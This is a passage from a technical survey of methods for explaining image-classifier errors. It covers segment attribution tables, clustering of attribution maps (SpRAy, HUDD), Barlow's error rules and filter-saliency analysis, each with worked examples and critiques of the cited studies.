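A segmentation model outlines the objects or parts in an image and labels each one, so it can find the mane in every photograph of a horse, wherever the horse stands. The average attribution on the mane can then be compared across photographs. Another approach compares photographs without naming regions. A clustering algorithm groups similar attribution maps, and a person then looks at what the images in each group have in common.

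### How a Segment Attribution Table works

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, summarise the maps of many images in a Segment Attribution Table. The steps are:

1. Compute an attribution map $A$ for each image, using any method.
2. Run a segmentation model that returns a set of regions. Each has a name $k_i$ and a mask $M_i$, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Regions may overlap, so a pixel can count towards both "head" and "eyes".
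3. Average the attribution inside each region:

$$\bar a_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{u,v}(M_i)_{u,v}\,A_{u,v}$$

where $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the region. If the map has negative values, take the absolute value of this average.

4. Rank the regions within each image, with 1 for the highest average.
5. Combine the tables of all the images by region name.

These averages don't depend on where a region lies, so the region can move between images without blurring them. The watermark that could appear anywhere in the image almost vanished from the mean map, but the average inside the watermark region is 75 times the level of an evenly spread map in every image, so it is still 75 times that level after averaging over images.

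Hinns and Martens tried the method on a network that tells horses from zebras, after adding watermarks to some of the zebra photographs. The average attribution per pixel was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. Averaging per pixel favours small regions. If the watermark covered 400 pixels and the mane 3,000, their total attributions would be 5.4 and 15.3, so the mane would have contributed almost three times as much. The average is good for finding small marks, but the total is a better measure of how much a region contributed to the score, provided the method's values add up to the score.

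Someone also has to decide which regions to look for. For Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve regions typical of each class, edited the lists, and gave them to a segmentation model that accepts written prompts. They widened each mask by two pixels because the maps tended to peak at the edges of regions. In 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, and the other leading regions were also parts of the face. A shortcut missing from the list won't appear in the table. The segmentation model can also divide a photograph into regions without prompts, but it may miss small ones.

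### Watermarks, rock walls and ink

Hinns and Martens tested how early a table can reveal a shortcut. They trained several networks on images of horses and zebras, with watermarks on a different proportion of the zebra images for each network, and computed the tables on test images in which every zebra had a watermark. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the training zebras had one, but accuracy hardly differed between test images with and without watermarks until the proportion passed 25%.

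Beyond that point, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At 50 points, the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse. The rank could therefore reveal early that the network relied on the watermark, but it was a poor measure of how much. The researchers had also put "watermark" on the list of regions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a shortcut nobody suspected.

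Hinns and Martens also used the Biased Action Recognition dataset, whose training photographs show each of six actions in a typical setting, such as climbers on rock walls and divers underwater. They trained one network on these photographs and another on a mixture that included other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network's maps put more attribution on the person and generally less on rock, water and sea. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables, which cover three actions for each of the two networks.

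An earlier method, in *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019), measured attribution on a single region, the ink that doctors use to mark where they will take a skin biopsy. The study had 12,563 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes and used a segmentation network to find the ink. It averaged the attribution on the ink in each image, then averaged those values over the images of each class.

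Attribution on ink was consistently high for melanoma and possibly also for moles and seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths). Yet these three classes had the least ink in training, with ink in 48 to 58% of their images, compared with 66 to 76% for the other four. The frequency of ink in each class therefore can't be the only reason some classes had higher attribution on it. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network may confuse ink with dark skin pigment, but they didn't test this. When they resampled the training images so that ink was equally common in every class, the variance between classes fell from 0.007 to 0.003, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

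Hinns and Martens object that a single number for ink is hard to interpret. An average of 15, for example, means little until one compares it with the average for another region, network or group of images.

### Splitting a table by correctness

The published tables are mainly by class, and none compares right and wrong predictions region by region. Pfau and colleagues came closest to this. They sorted the images by attribution on ink and measured accuracy on increasingly large subsets, starting with the images that had the least. As they added images with more attribution on ink, accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis but fell for the other five classes.

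One would expect this if the network uses ink as evidence for those two classes, because ink would then help when the lesion belongs to one of them and cause errors when it doesn't. Pooling the seven classes would mix these opposite effects. The trends look very regular (Kendall's rank correlation was 0.81 for the two classes and −0.89 for the others), but each subset contains all the images of the previous one, so neighbouring points were bound to be similar.

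Splitting a full table takes little extra work. One records the true and predicted class next to each image's rows, explains the same output for every image, and combines the rows separately for each group. Take the invented test set of wolves and huskies, with the wolf-minus-husky margin as the explained output, and suppose that snow adds 2 to the margin wherever it appears:

| Group | Images | Images with snow | Snow's average where present | Snow's average over all images |
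|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 80 | 40 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| False alarms | 30 | 24 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Hinns and Martens define two kinds of average. Relative aggregation uses only the images in which the segmentation model found the region. Absolute aggregation uses every image and counts a missing region as zero. The absolute average therefore equals the relative average multiplied by the share of images that contain the region.

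The relative averages show that the network uses snow in the same way in all three groups, and the counts show that snow is more common in the false alarms. A reader who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the network relies more heavily on snow when it raises a false alarm. A table should include all of these columns, since the relative average describes the network's behaviour and the count describes the photographs.

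The averages should also keep their signs, since absolute values can hide a difference between the groups, as in the X-ray example with two hospitals.

Ranks are more sensitive to missing regions. In absolute aggregation, a missing region is ranked one place below the last region found in that image, so it would be fifth in an image with four regions and twelfth in an image with eleven, even though it is absent from both.

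Suppose that the eyes rank first and the head second whenever both are visible. The eyes are visible in 95% of correctly classified photographs but in only 60% of misclassified ones. When they are hidden, the head moves up to first and the eyes get rank 9, because the segmentation model found eight other regions. The average ranks are then:

| | Eyes | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 1.4 | 1.95 |
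| Wrong predictions | 4.2 | 1.6 |

The eyes rank first in every photograph that shows them, although the network seems to switch from the eyes to the head when it makes mistakes. Hinns and Martens found a related problem when they compared six attribution methods on photographs of Chihuahuas. The methods agreed closely, but part of the agreement came from the segmentation, because regions it found more often tended to rank higher regardless of the method. They therefore print the relative rank and the number of images next to each region's name.

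Segmentation errors can also differ between the groups. In their 2024 work on counterfactual frequency tables, Hinns and Martens noticed that their segmentation model often labelled zebras as horses. If the classifier misclassifies a husky, the segmentation model may well mislabel it too, so it is worth checking a sample of masks from both correct and incorrect predictions.

### Overlap with a region needs a measured chance level

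A common summary is the share of the most highly attributed pixels that fall inside a region. Interpreting it requires comparing it with the share expected from an uninformative map. This is usually taken to be the region's share of the image's area, as in the anatomical enrichment score for chest X-rays, but that assumes uninformative maps are spread evenly. Suppose a method tends to highlight the centre of any photograph, and an object near the centre fills 25% of the frame. The maps might then put 45% of their attribution on the object, 1.8 times the object's share of the area, without reflecting anything about the network.

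Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measured the chance level instead. They studied two networks that estimate from ultrasound videos of the heart what fraction of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. These networks predict a number instead of a class, but the problem with overlap is the same. For each video, they generated random maps, applied the same threshold as for the real ones, and calculated their overlap with an expert's outline of the ventricle. The average overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up less of the picture.

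Correctly and incorrectly classified images also need separate chance levels, because object sizes may differ between the two groups. A chance level based on random maps may still not account for a method's tendency to highlight the centre of the image. Scoring each image's map against the region outlined in another image from the same group can correct for this.

A correct chance level doesn't solve the whole problem, because overlap compares a map with an outline and doesn't measure whether the network needs what is inside it. Han and Kim tested this by replacing the ventricle with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound picture. As a control, they replaced an equally large area outside the ventricle. The network's dependence on the ventricle in one video is

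$$u=|f(x_{\text{region}})-f(x)|-|f(x_{\text{control}})-f(x)|$$

where $f(x)$ is the original prediction and the other two terms are the predictions after each replacement. The results for adults were:

| | VideoMAE (a transformer) | R(2+1)D (a convolutional network) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, as a multiple of measured chance | 3.55 | 4.20 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | 2.0 | 6.0 |
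| Videos where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% |

The overlaps differ by only 18%, but the networks differ threefold in how much the ventricle mattered relative to the control. Even in the videos where neither area mattered, the maps overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 and 2.42 times chance. Overlap also did poorly at identifying which videos depended on the ventricle, with an AUC of 0.52 for VideoMAE, close to guessing, and 0.67 for R(2+1)D.

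The attribution methods also differed, with a transformer-specific one for VideoMAE and Grad-CAM for R(2+1)D, so the difference in overlap may come partly from the methods. The choice of method doesn't affect the threefold difference, which was measured by replacing the outlined ventricle, without using attribution maps.

### Removing a region to see whether it matters

Removing a region is therefore the natural way to check a table of attributions, but the result depends on what replaces the region and how much is removed. A black patch in an ultrasound picture is an unusual feature that the network may respond to, so Han and Kim filled the gap with pixels from the same picture. When they replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the expert had outlined, the effect was no larger than the control's (0.0173 against 0.0182), because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. Similarly,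 if a photograph has two patches of snow and either is enough for the network's prediction, removing one will wrongly suggest that snow doesn't matter.

Counterfactual frequency tables consist entirely of such removals. Hinns and Martens edit one named region at a time and count how often the predicted class changes:

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l)=\sum_x\sum_j\mathbf 1\big[\text{region } j \text{ has label } l\ \text{ and }\ g(x,j)\neq c_x\big]$$

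Here $c_x$ is the original prediction for image $x$, and $g(x,j)$ is the prediction after editing region $j$. The edit can blur the region, change its colour, or inpaint it, which means using an image generator to fill it with something plausible. In the climbing photographs from the biased action dataset, 46% of the edits that changed the prediction were to rock regions.

In another experiment, they put watermarks on 10% of the horse photographs in a training set of horses and zebras. Removing the watermark changed the prediction in 1.2% of all images, less often than removing trees (5.3%), grass (4.6%) and several other regions. But among images where the segmentation model had found a watermark, removing it changed the prediction in 24.5%, the highest rate of any region that occurred in at least 20 images. Like an attribution average, the overall rate depends on both how often a region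 occurs and how much it matters when present.

The watermark's lead was slim, with banners at 23.8% and rock at 21.7%. Hinns and Martens also edited the regions differently, inpainting the watermarks and blurring most other regions. Inpainting can also make unintended changes. When they replaced the water around a boat with grass, the generator altered the passengers' faces and added some text.

Hinns and Martens suggest making a table for misclassified images only, or for edits that correct a mistake, although they don't show one. Counting changed predictions could be misleading here, because wrong predictions usually have smaller margins, so almost any edit will change more of them. Suppose that snow adds 2 to the wolf-minus-husky margin in every photograph. Removing it from a correct detection with a margin of 5 leaves 3, which doesn't change the prediction, but removing it from a false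 alarm with a margin of 1 leaves −1, which does. A better measure is the change in the margin minus the change from editing a control region of the same size.

The reverse test keeps a region and removes everything else. Pfau and colleagues replaced everything except the ink with the image's average colour. Their original network gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the images. The network trained with equal amounts of ink in every class switched to the catch-all class "Other" for 79%, which seems a more sensible response to a picture with no lesion.

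This suggests that the original network could reach many of its diagnoses from ink alone, but it might instead give the same default answer to any nearly blank image. The second explanation is plausible because a network trained only on ink reached just 28% accuracy, no better than always predicting the most common class. Testing the original network on blank images would help distinguish the two explanations.

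### Clustering the maps of one class

If nobody knows which regions to name, one can let an algorithm sort the maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. First, one computes an LRP map $h_i$ for each image of a class, often at reduced size. The similarity between two maps is

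$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. One usually keeps only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours. The links form a network of maps, and the first few eigenvectors of the matrix $I-D^{-1}S$ give each map a short list of coordinates. ($S$ contains the similarities, and the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the sum of each map's similarities.) Maps with strong links end up close together, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate them. A person then looks at the images in each cluster and decides what the network was using.

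The best-known discovery of this kind is that a classifier recognised horses in the PASCAL VOC photographs by a copyright mark in the corner. Most of the horse images had no mark, so someone checking a few maps at random could easily have missed it.

Clusters can also support a comparison by correctness. Suppose an algorithm clusters the maps of all 110 images that the network called wolf, and separates the 64 images with snow from the 46 without. The snowy cluster contains 24 of the 30 false alarms, so 38% of its predictions are wrong, compared with 13% in the other cluster. No one has to name the regions until they inspect the clusters.

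### Clusters that sort by position

Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy sorts pixel maps by position. The squared distance between two maps is

$$\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert^2=\lVert h_1\rVert^2+\lVert h_2\rVert^2-2\,h_1\!\cdot h_2$$

and the last term is zero if the maps highlight different pixels. A map that highlights a watermark in the top left corner is then just as far from one that highlights the same watermark in the bottom right as it is from an equally strong map of a horse's head. The algorithm has no way to recognise that two of the three maps show the same thing. When Hinns and Martens applied SpRAy to handwritten digits placed in four different positions, it grouped the images by position more than by digit.

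This may only be a nuisance with hundreds of images, since a person would see watermarks in each of four clusters and could merge them. But 30 false alarms would put only seven or eight in each corner, and the clusters might be too small to notice.

The usual response is to cluster relevance values from inside the network instead of those at the pixels. LRP already computes these values as it propagates relevance back to the pixels. In a convolutional layer, a watermark activates the same feature maps wherever it appears, so summing the relevance in each feature map over all positions gives roughly the same list of numbers for a watermark in any corner. The list also distinguishes features that occupy the same pixels, such as the texture and colour of a background, which a pixel map can't do.

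Summing relevance over the positions in each feature map is essential. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes relevance in AlexNet's eighth layer as a table of 169 positions by 256 feature maps. When these tables are compared entry by entry, position still matters, though more coarsely than with pixels.

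### Clustering only the errors

Fahmy and colleagues developed HUDD, a method for finding the causes of errors in neural networks used in cars. It computes LRP heatmaps for the network's internal layers, using only the images that the network got wrong. For each layer, it rescales the heatmaps, measures the distance between every pair, and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the variation within groups. It then chooses the layer and number of clusters that give compact clusters, and an engineer looks at a few images from each cluster. The distances compare heatmaps entry by entry, so position can affect the clusters unless the chosen layer has no spatial positions.

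One of the networks classified the direction of a driver's gaze into eight classes. It made 5,371 errors on 132,630 simulated images of eyes, and HUDD sorted the errors into 16 clusters. In two of the clusters that Fahmy and colleagues illustrate, the pupil is barely visible. In two others, the gaze is close to the boundary between two directions. A fifth shows eyes looking straight ahead, which none of the eight classes covers. Inspecting five images per cluster would take 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors.

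A simulator had made the images, so the researchers could check the clusters against its settings. A cluster passed if the range of some setting was much narrower than in the errors as a whole, and the setting's average was close to a value known to be difficult. The pass rates were 87% for gaze, 88% for head position and 57% for detecting closed eyes. The test was fairly easy to pass for gaze angle. The boundaries between directions are 45 degrees apart, and "close" meant within 11.25 degrees, so half of all possible angles counted as close.

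HUDD also selects new training images that resemble the clusters. Fahmy and colleagues retrained each network with them and compared the result with retraining on the same number of newly labelled images chosen at random:

| Task | Accuracy before | Best result with random selection | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
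| Head position | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD's largest gain was 30.24 percentage points, but random selection gained 28.84 points in the same case. HUDD's advantage over random selection ranged from 0.30 to 2.08 points. Even these figures may overstate the advantage, because the researchers found the clusters in the test set's errors, chose new images similar to those errors, and measured accuracy on the same test set.

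Clustering only the errors also leaves out the comparison with correct predictions. Applied to the 30 false alarms for "wolf", it might find a cluster of 24 huskies in snow, but it would miss the 40 wolves in snow that the network classified correctly. Fahmy and colleagues had this problem when choosing new images. Every image has a nearest cluster of errors, including images the network handles well, so they had to limit how many each cluster could accept. A comparison by correctness should also assign the correct predictions to the clusters and calculate an error rate for each cluster.

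### How well clusters recover known causes

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on data where they knew the shortcut. In most of their datasets, 98% of the images in at least one class had the same value of the shortcut feature, and the smallest groups had ten images among a thousand. In Squares, the simplest dataset, the class depended on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background.

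In the version of Squares where the shortcut was strongest, the network classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images was only 1.8% in its worst group. Splitting the training images by correctness would have revealed nothing because they would all have been in one group, but SpRAy sorted them by background almost perfectly.

SpRAy did much worse on more realistic images. The task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there. The watermark was always in the bottom right corner, so its position can't explain this result. Delzer and Bender suspect that the tiny groups and the gradual change in opacity caused it. When the shortcut was a person's gender, they could not obtain usable groups at all, and the clusters often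 followed the background colour instead.

Using internal layers helped. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last two usually worked best for the other datasets. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced their results.

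They then measured whether SpRAy's groups were good enough for repairing the network. One repair method, RR-ClArC, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and retrains the network to be less sensitive to it. It needs to know which images have the shortcut. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't. It alters images until the prediction changes, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too, and adds the images where it hasn't to the training set. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut:

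| Dataset | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true groups | RR-ClArC, SpRAy groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, shortcut in both classes | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, shortcut in one class | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiles, shortcut in both classes | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Tumour tissue, shortcut in one class | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

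With SpRAy's groups, RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on both smiles and follicles, and it left the follicle network worse than before. The 7-point gain on the first row is probably noise, because SpRAy's groups there nearly matched the true ones and the researchers chose settings using only two validation images from each of the smallest groups. CFKD did best overall, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it information the other methods lacked.

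HUDD's developers, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, later compared it with simpler alternatives in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023). They took images that six networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by adding a face mask, blurring the picture or darkening it. They then tried 99 combinations of features and clustering algorithms, and measured each cluster's purity, the share of its images with the same cause of failure. The median purity was 65% for combinations that used heatmaps or a compressed version of the image, and 80% for those that used features from a standard network trained on ImageNet. The best of these ImageNet combinations reached 95%.

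Attaoui and colleagues explain that heatmaps show which pixels influenced the output, whereas blur and darkness affect every pixel. Two blurred faces can have different heatmaps if a shadow falls on the mouth in one and on the eyes in the other. For four of the six networks, all the added causes affected the whole image (noise, blur, darkness or a change of scale), so the test favoured features that describe the whole image.

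A cluster with high purity also may not show what the classifier relied on. Clustering on features from a separate network groups photographs that look alike, so it would put huskies in snow together even if the classifier ignored the snow and mistook their faces for wolves' faces. To find out whether the classifier relied on the snow, one would still have to remove it and see whether the margin changes.

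## Comparing internal features and filters on right and wrong predictions

A convolutional filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs, so averaging its feature map over all positions gives one number for how strongly the pattern is present. In ResNet-50, the last averaging step produces 2,048 of these numbers per image, called features. Each feature, such as feature 995, comes from the same filter in every image, so one can average it over a group of images without blurring.

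Each class score is a weighted sum of these features. If feature $j$ has the value $a_j(x)$ in image $x$ and the weight $w_j^k$ for class $k$, the difference between its average contributions to the wolf-minus-husky margin in right and wrong predictions is

$$\big(w_j^{\text{wolf}}-w_j^{\text{husky}}\big)\big(\bar a_j^R-\bar a_j^W\big)$$

The weights are the same for every image, so the groups can differ only in how strongly the feature is present. The mean maps of the linear digit classifier followed the same formula, but only when the digits were centred.

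The drawback is that feature 995 has no name, so someone has to work out what pattern it responds to. In a table of named regions, the rows already have labels such as "mane" and "snow".

### Barlow's search for features that go with errors

Barlow, which Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, developed, looks for feature values at which a classifier makes unusually many mistakes. The features come from a second, "robust" network. During its training, an algorithm alters each image, within a fixed limit, in whatever way raises the loss most, and the network has to learn to classify the altered image. People find the features of robust networks easier to recognise. The procedure is:

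1. Run every image through the robust network and record its features.
2. Group the images by true class or by predicted class, and mark which ones the classifier under study got wrong.
3. Within a group, keep the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the errors, meaning those that most reduce the uncertainty about whether a prediction is wrong.
4. Fit a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts errors from these features. Each end point, or leaf, is a rule such as "feature 995 is below 0.1428".
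5. Report the leaves where the error rate is well above the group's average and which cover a sizeable share of the group's errors.

Singla and colleagues applied this to an ordinary ResNet-50. They used ImageNet's training images because there are about 1,300 per class, compared with 50 in the validation set. Some of the rules from trees with a single split were:

| Group | Rule | Error rate in the group | Error rate under the rule | Share of errors covered |
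|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class "monastery" | Little greenery (feature 995) | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35% |
| True class "purse" | No clear buckle (feature 1456) | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64% |
| True class "tiger cat" | No close-up face (feature 544) | 49.7% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Predicted class "bakery" | No shelves of sweets (feature 443) | 27.0% | 38.8% | 78% |
| Predicted class "Rhodesian ridgeback" | No dog collar (feature 1634) | 20.9% | 31.8% | 46% |

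The figures for monasteries imply that about 22% of the photographs had little greenery, and that the network misclassified 32% of the rest. Singla and colleagues score a whole tree by multiplying each leaf's error rate by its share of the errors and adding up the results. For monasteries this gives 0.635 × 0.354 + 0.318 × 0.646 = 0.43, compared with 0.39 without a split. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor score because a tree can have a leaf with twice the usual error rate and still predict "correct" for every image if no leaf's error rate exceeds 50%.

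Barlow picks the best split from many candidates and measures its error rate on the same images, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. But the leaf contains about 280 monastery photographs, so chance can't explain a rise of 25 percentage points. Wrong labels are a bigger worry. The sample of "tiger cat" photographs in *ChannelExplorer* included a cluster of tigers, and a tiger would probably have a low value on a feature for a close-up cat's face, so some of the "errors" under that rule may be correct answers.

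Grouping by true class gave more useful trees than grouping by predicted class. With a single split, 60% of the 1,000 true-class groups had a leading leaf that raised the error rate by more than 10 points and covered more than 20% of the errors, compared with 21% of the predicted-class groups. With three levels, these shares rose to 90% and 65%.

### A rule can come from the photographs alone

Singla and colleagues suggest that the collar is important to the network for recognising ridgebacks. But a network that ignores collars can produce the same kind of rule. Suppose such a network labels 100 dogs as ridgebacks and is right about 80 of them. If 40 of the 80 ridgebacks wear collars but only 5 of the other 20 dogs do, then the network is wrong about 5 of the 45 dogs with collars (11%) and 15 of the 55 without (27%). The collar helps to tell the breeds apart in these photographs, whether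 or not the network uses it.

This explanation doesn't apply when the true class is fixed, since every photograph in the group shows a monastery. If greenery had no effect on the network and wasn't correlated with anything else that mattered, the error rate would be about the same with and without it. But greenery may well be correlated with other things that matter. For example, a photograph of a monastery's interior has no greenery and also lacks the towers and walls that the network probably relies on.

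The features also come from a different network than the one that made the errors. Singla and colleagues say the features can be treated as attributes of the data, and describe the whole analysis as correlational. They leave the user to decide whether a feature is a shortcut or a genuine part of the object that the network relies on too much, such as the buckle on a purse.

### Finding out what a feature means

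Barlow helps people name a feature by showing the six images in the group that activate it most, heatmaps of where it is active, and versions of the images altered to increase its activation. Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 of these displays to crowd workers, with nearly every display seen by five workers. For more than 800 of the features, the workers' average ratings for ease and confidence were above the middle of the scale. Workers chose the heatmaps as the most useful part of the display in 43% of answers.

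Workers could be confident about a feature without agreeing on what it showed. They found one feature from images classified as "scuba diver" easy to describe, but their descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and 10 could do so for both. The first group came from a set that crowd workers had found easy, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for typical groups. One participant thought a feature associated with "seat belt" errors was a hair detector. The most popular remedy was collecting more varied photographs, but the study didn't test whether any proposed remedy reduced errors.

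Features can also come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), people still have to name these features by inspecting images, because vision has no equivalent of the automated labelling that language models provide for text features. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found recognisable aircraft parts among the features of an aircraft classifier, but some features mixed several meanings.

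The patches where a feature is most active also may not show everything that activates it, because every patch in a vision transformer receives information from the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) applied attribution methods to a feature instead of to a class score, and found a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Someone who looked only at the most active patches could have named it "open mouth", and would then have misread any difference in its activation between right and wrong predictions.

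A name for an internal feature may fit in one class but not in another. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested this on about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in which people had outlined 18 attributes, such as wheels and floppy ears. For each feature of a robust ResNet-50, they took the ten training images in a class that activated the feature most, made Grad-CAM maps for it, and measured how much the maps overlapped with the outlines. They then chose the feature that best matched each attribute. For floppy ears on dogs and wheels on cars, the overlap stayed high on new images of the same class.

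When Moayeri and colleagues repeated the search without separating the classes, the chosen features were about as active in images without the attribute as in images with it. They concluded that one has to filter by class before linking a feature to an attribute. One of the two results concerns where the feature is active and the other how strongly, but both are a reason not to pool classes when comparing features. A feature with the same number may mean different things in different classes. One practitioner who tried Barlow remarked that the model used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas.

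### Filters that the loss is most sensitive to

Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, start from the errors and look for the filters behind them, without having to name anything first. For an image $x$, the saliency of filter $j$ is the average absolute gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's $n_j$ weights $\theta_{j,i}$:

$$S_j(x)=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_{j,i}}\right|,\qquad \hat S_j(x)=\frac{S_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

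Early layers have larger gradients on nearly every image. To correct for this, the second formula subtracts the filter's mean over the validation set, $\mu_j$, and divides by its standard deviation, $\sigma_j$. The standardised values for all the filters make up the image's saliency profile.

Levin and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's profiles separately over right and wrong predictions on ImageNet. Wrong predictions had higher values, especially in the deep layers. For right predictions, the early layers often had the highest values.

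These are not two separate findings. Each filter's standardised values average zero over the whole validation set. If the network is right on 76% of the images, and filter $j$ averages $m_j^R$ on those and $m_j^W$ on the rest, then

$$0.76\,m_j^R+0.24\,m_j^W=0$$

so $m_j^R$ is always about −0.32 times $m_j^W$. The filters that are furthest above zero on errors must be the furthest below zero on correct predictions.

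Much of the difference between right and wrong predictions can come from the loss gradient's factor of $1-p_t$ (one minus the true-class probability), which is larger on errors. Standardising doesn't remove this factor, because it uses the same $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for every image, while the factor varies between images. Suppose a filter's margin gradient has the same size in every image, and $1-p_t$ is 0.8 on every error and 0.1 on every correct prediction. The filter's standardised average is then 1.78 on errors and −0.56 on correct predictions, even though the network uses the filter the same way in both cases.

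The factor doesn't favour deep layers directly, but it could contribute to the pattern across layers. If another filter's margin gradient had a standard deviation across images as large as its mean, $\sigma_j$ would be larger and the average on errors would be only 1.06. The early filters may vary more for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how much texture a photograph contains. Dividing each image's gradients by their total before standardising would show how much of the pattern remains.

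The same factor complicates a result in the appendix to *Where do Models go Wrong?* On average, 89.0% of the ten images with the most similar profiles to a correctly classified image were also classified correctly, compared with 10.8% for a misclassified image. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, all the gradients are close to zero, so every such image has almost the same profile, $-\mu_j/\sigma_j$, and these images would be neighbours regardless of their content.

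Similarities among the errors are more informative. The nearest neighbours of a misclassified photograph were mostly errors between the same two classes, in either direction. For example, a great Pyrenees mistaken for a kuvasz (another large white dog) had neighbours with the same mistake or its reverse. The reverse mistakes are expected, because swapping the two classes changes only the sign of the margin gradient, which the absolute value removes. Levin and colleagues noticed that neighbouring confusions of beagles and basset hounds were photographs taken from above or without the legs in view, which hid the difference in leg length.

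### Switching filters off

Levin and colleagues tested the ranking by switching off the highest-ranked filters, setting their weights and biases to zero. They did this separately for each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set. Switching off up to 100 filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by as much as 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters and almost nothing for the lowest-ranked ones. The best result came from switching off about 30 filters, roughly 0.1% of the network's total, which corrected 12% of the errors. Switching off more filters began to remove evidence for the right answer as well.

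The average profiles compare different images, which differ in $1-p_t$. The pruning test compares filters within the same image, where $1-p_t is the same for every filter, so that factor can't explain why the top filters matter more than random ones. Because the test changes the network and observes the result, it also shows that the wrong answers depend on these filters, which the profiles don't show.

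Correcting some errors by switching off the top filters doesn't establish that those filters were malfunctioning. In the appendix to *Where do Models go Wrong?*, switching them off also lowered confidence on correctly classified images, so the ranking seems to find filters that matter to the output, whether it is right or wrong. The corrected errors are more specific evidence of malfunction, but 88% of the errors remained, and some of the corrected ones may have been so close to the decision boundary that many other changes would also have corrected them. A filter can also have a large gradient because it should respond more strongly, in which case switching it off is the wrong fix.

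In a second experiment, Levin and colleagues adjusted selected filters instead, taking one step of gradient descent on one misclassified photograph at a time. Updating the top 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these photographs as updating the whole network. Updating the top filters also corrected more of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours than updating random filters did. These neighbours came from the misclassified images of ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set.

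This supports the idea that neighbours share a cause, but a simpler explanation is that the update just makes the network more likely to predict "great Pyrenees". That would correct other missed Pyrenees and turn some correctly classified kuvasz into errors. The experiment couldn't detect these new errors because all the neighbours were misclassified to begin with. *Where do Models go Wrong?* acknowledges that the updates introduced new errors. Counting the errors that each update caused among photographs of the two classes would help to show whether it repaired a feature or shifted predictions from one class to the other.

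### From the filters back to the photograph

Levin and colleagues also computed which pixels drive the top filters' saliency. They multiplied the ten highest values in the profile by 100, and took the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the distance between the original profile and this exaggerated one. In a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale", the resulting map highlighted a seal and a boat. Covering them changed the probabilities as follows:

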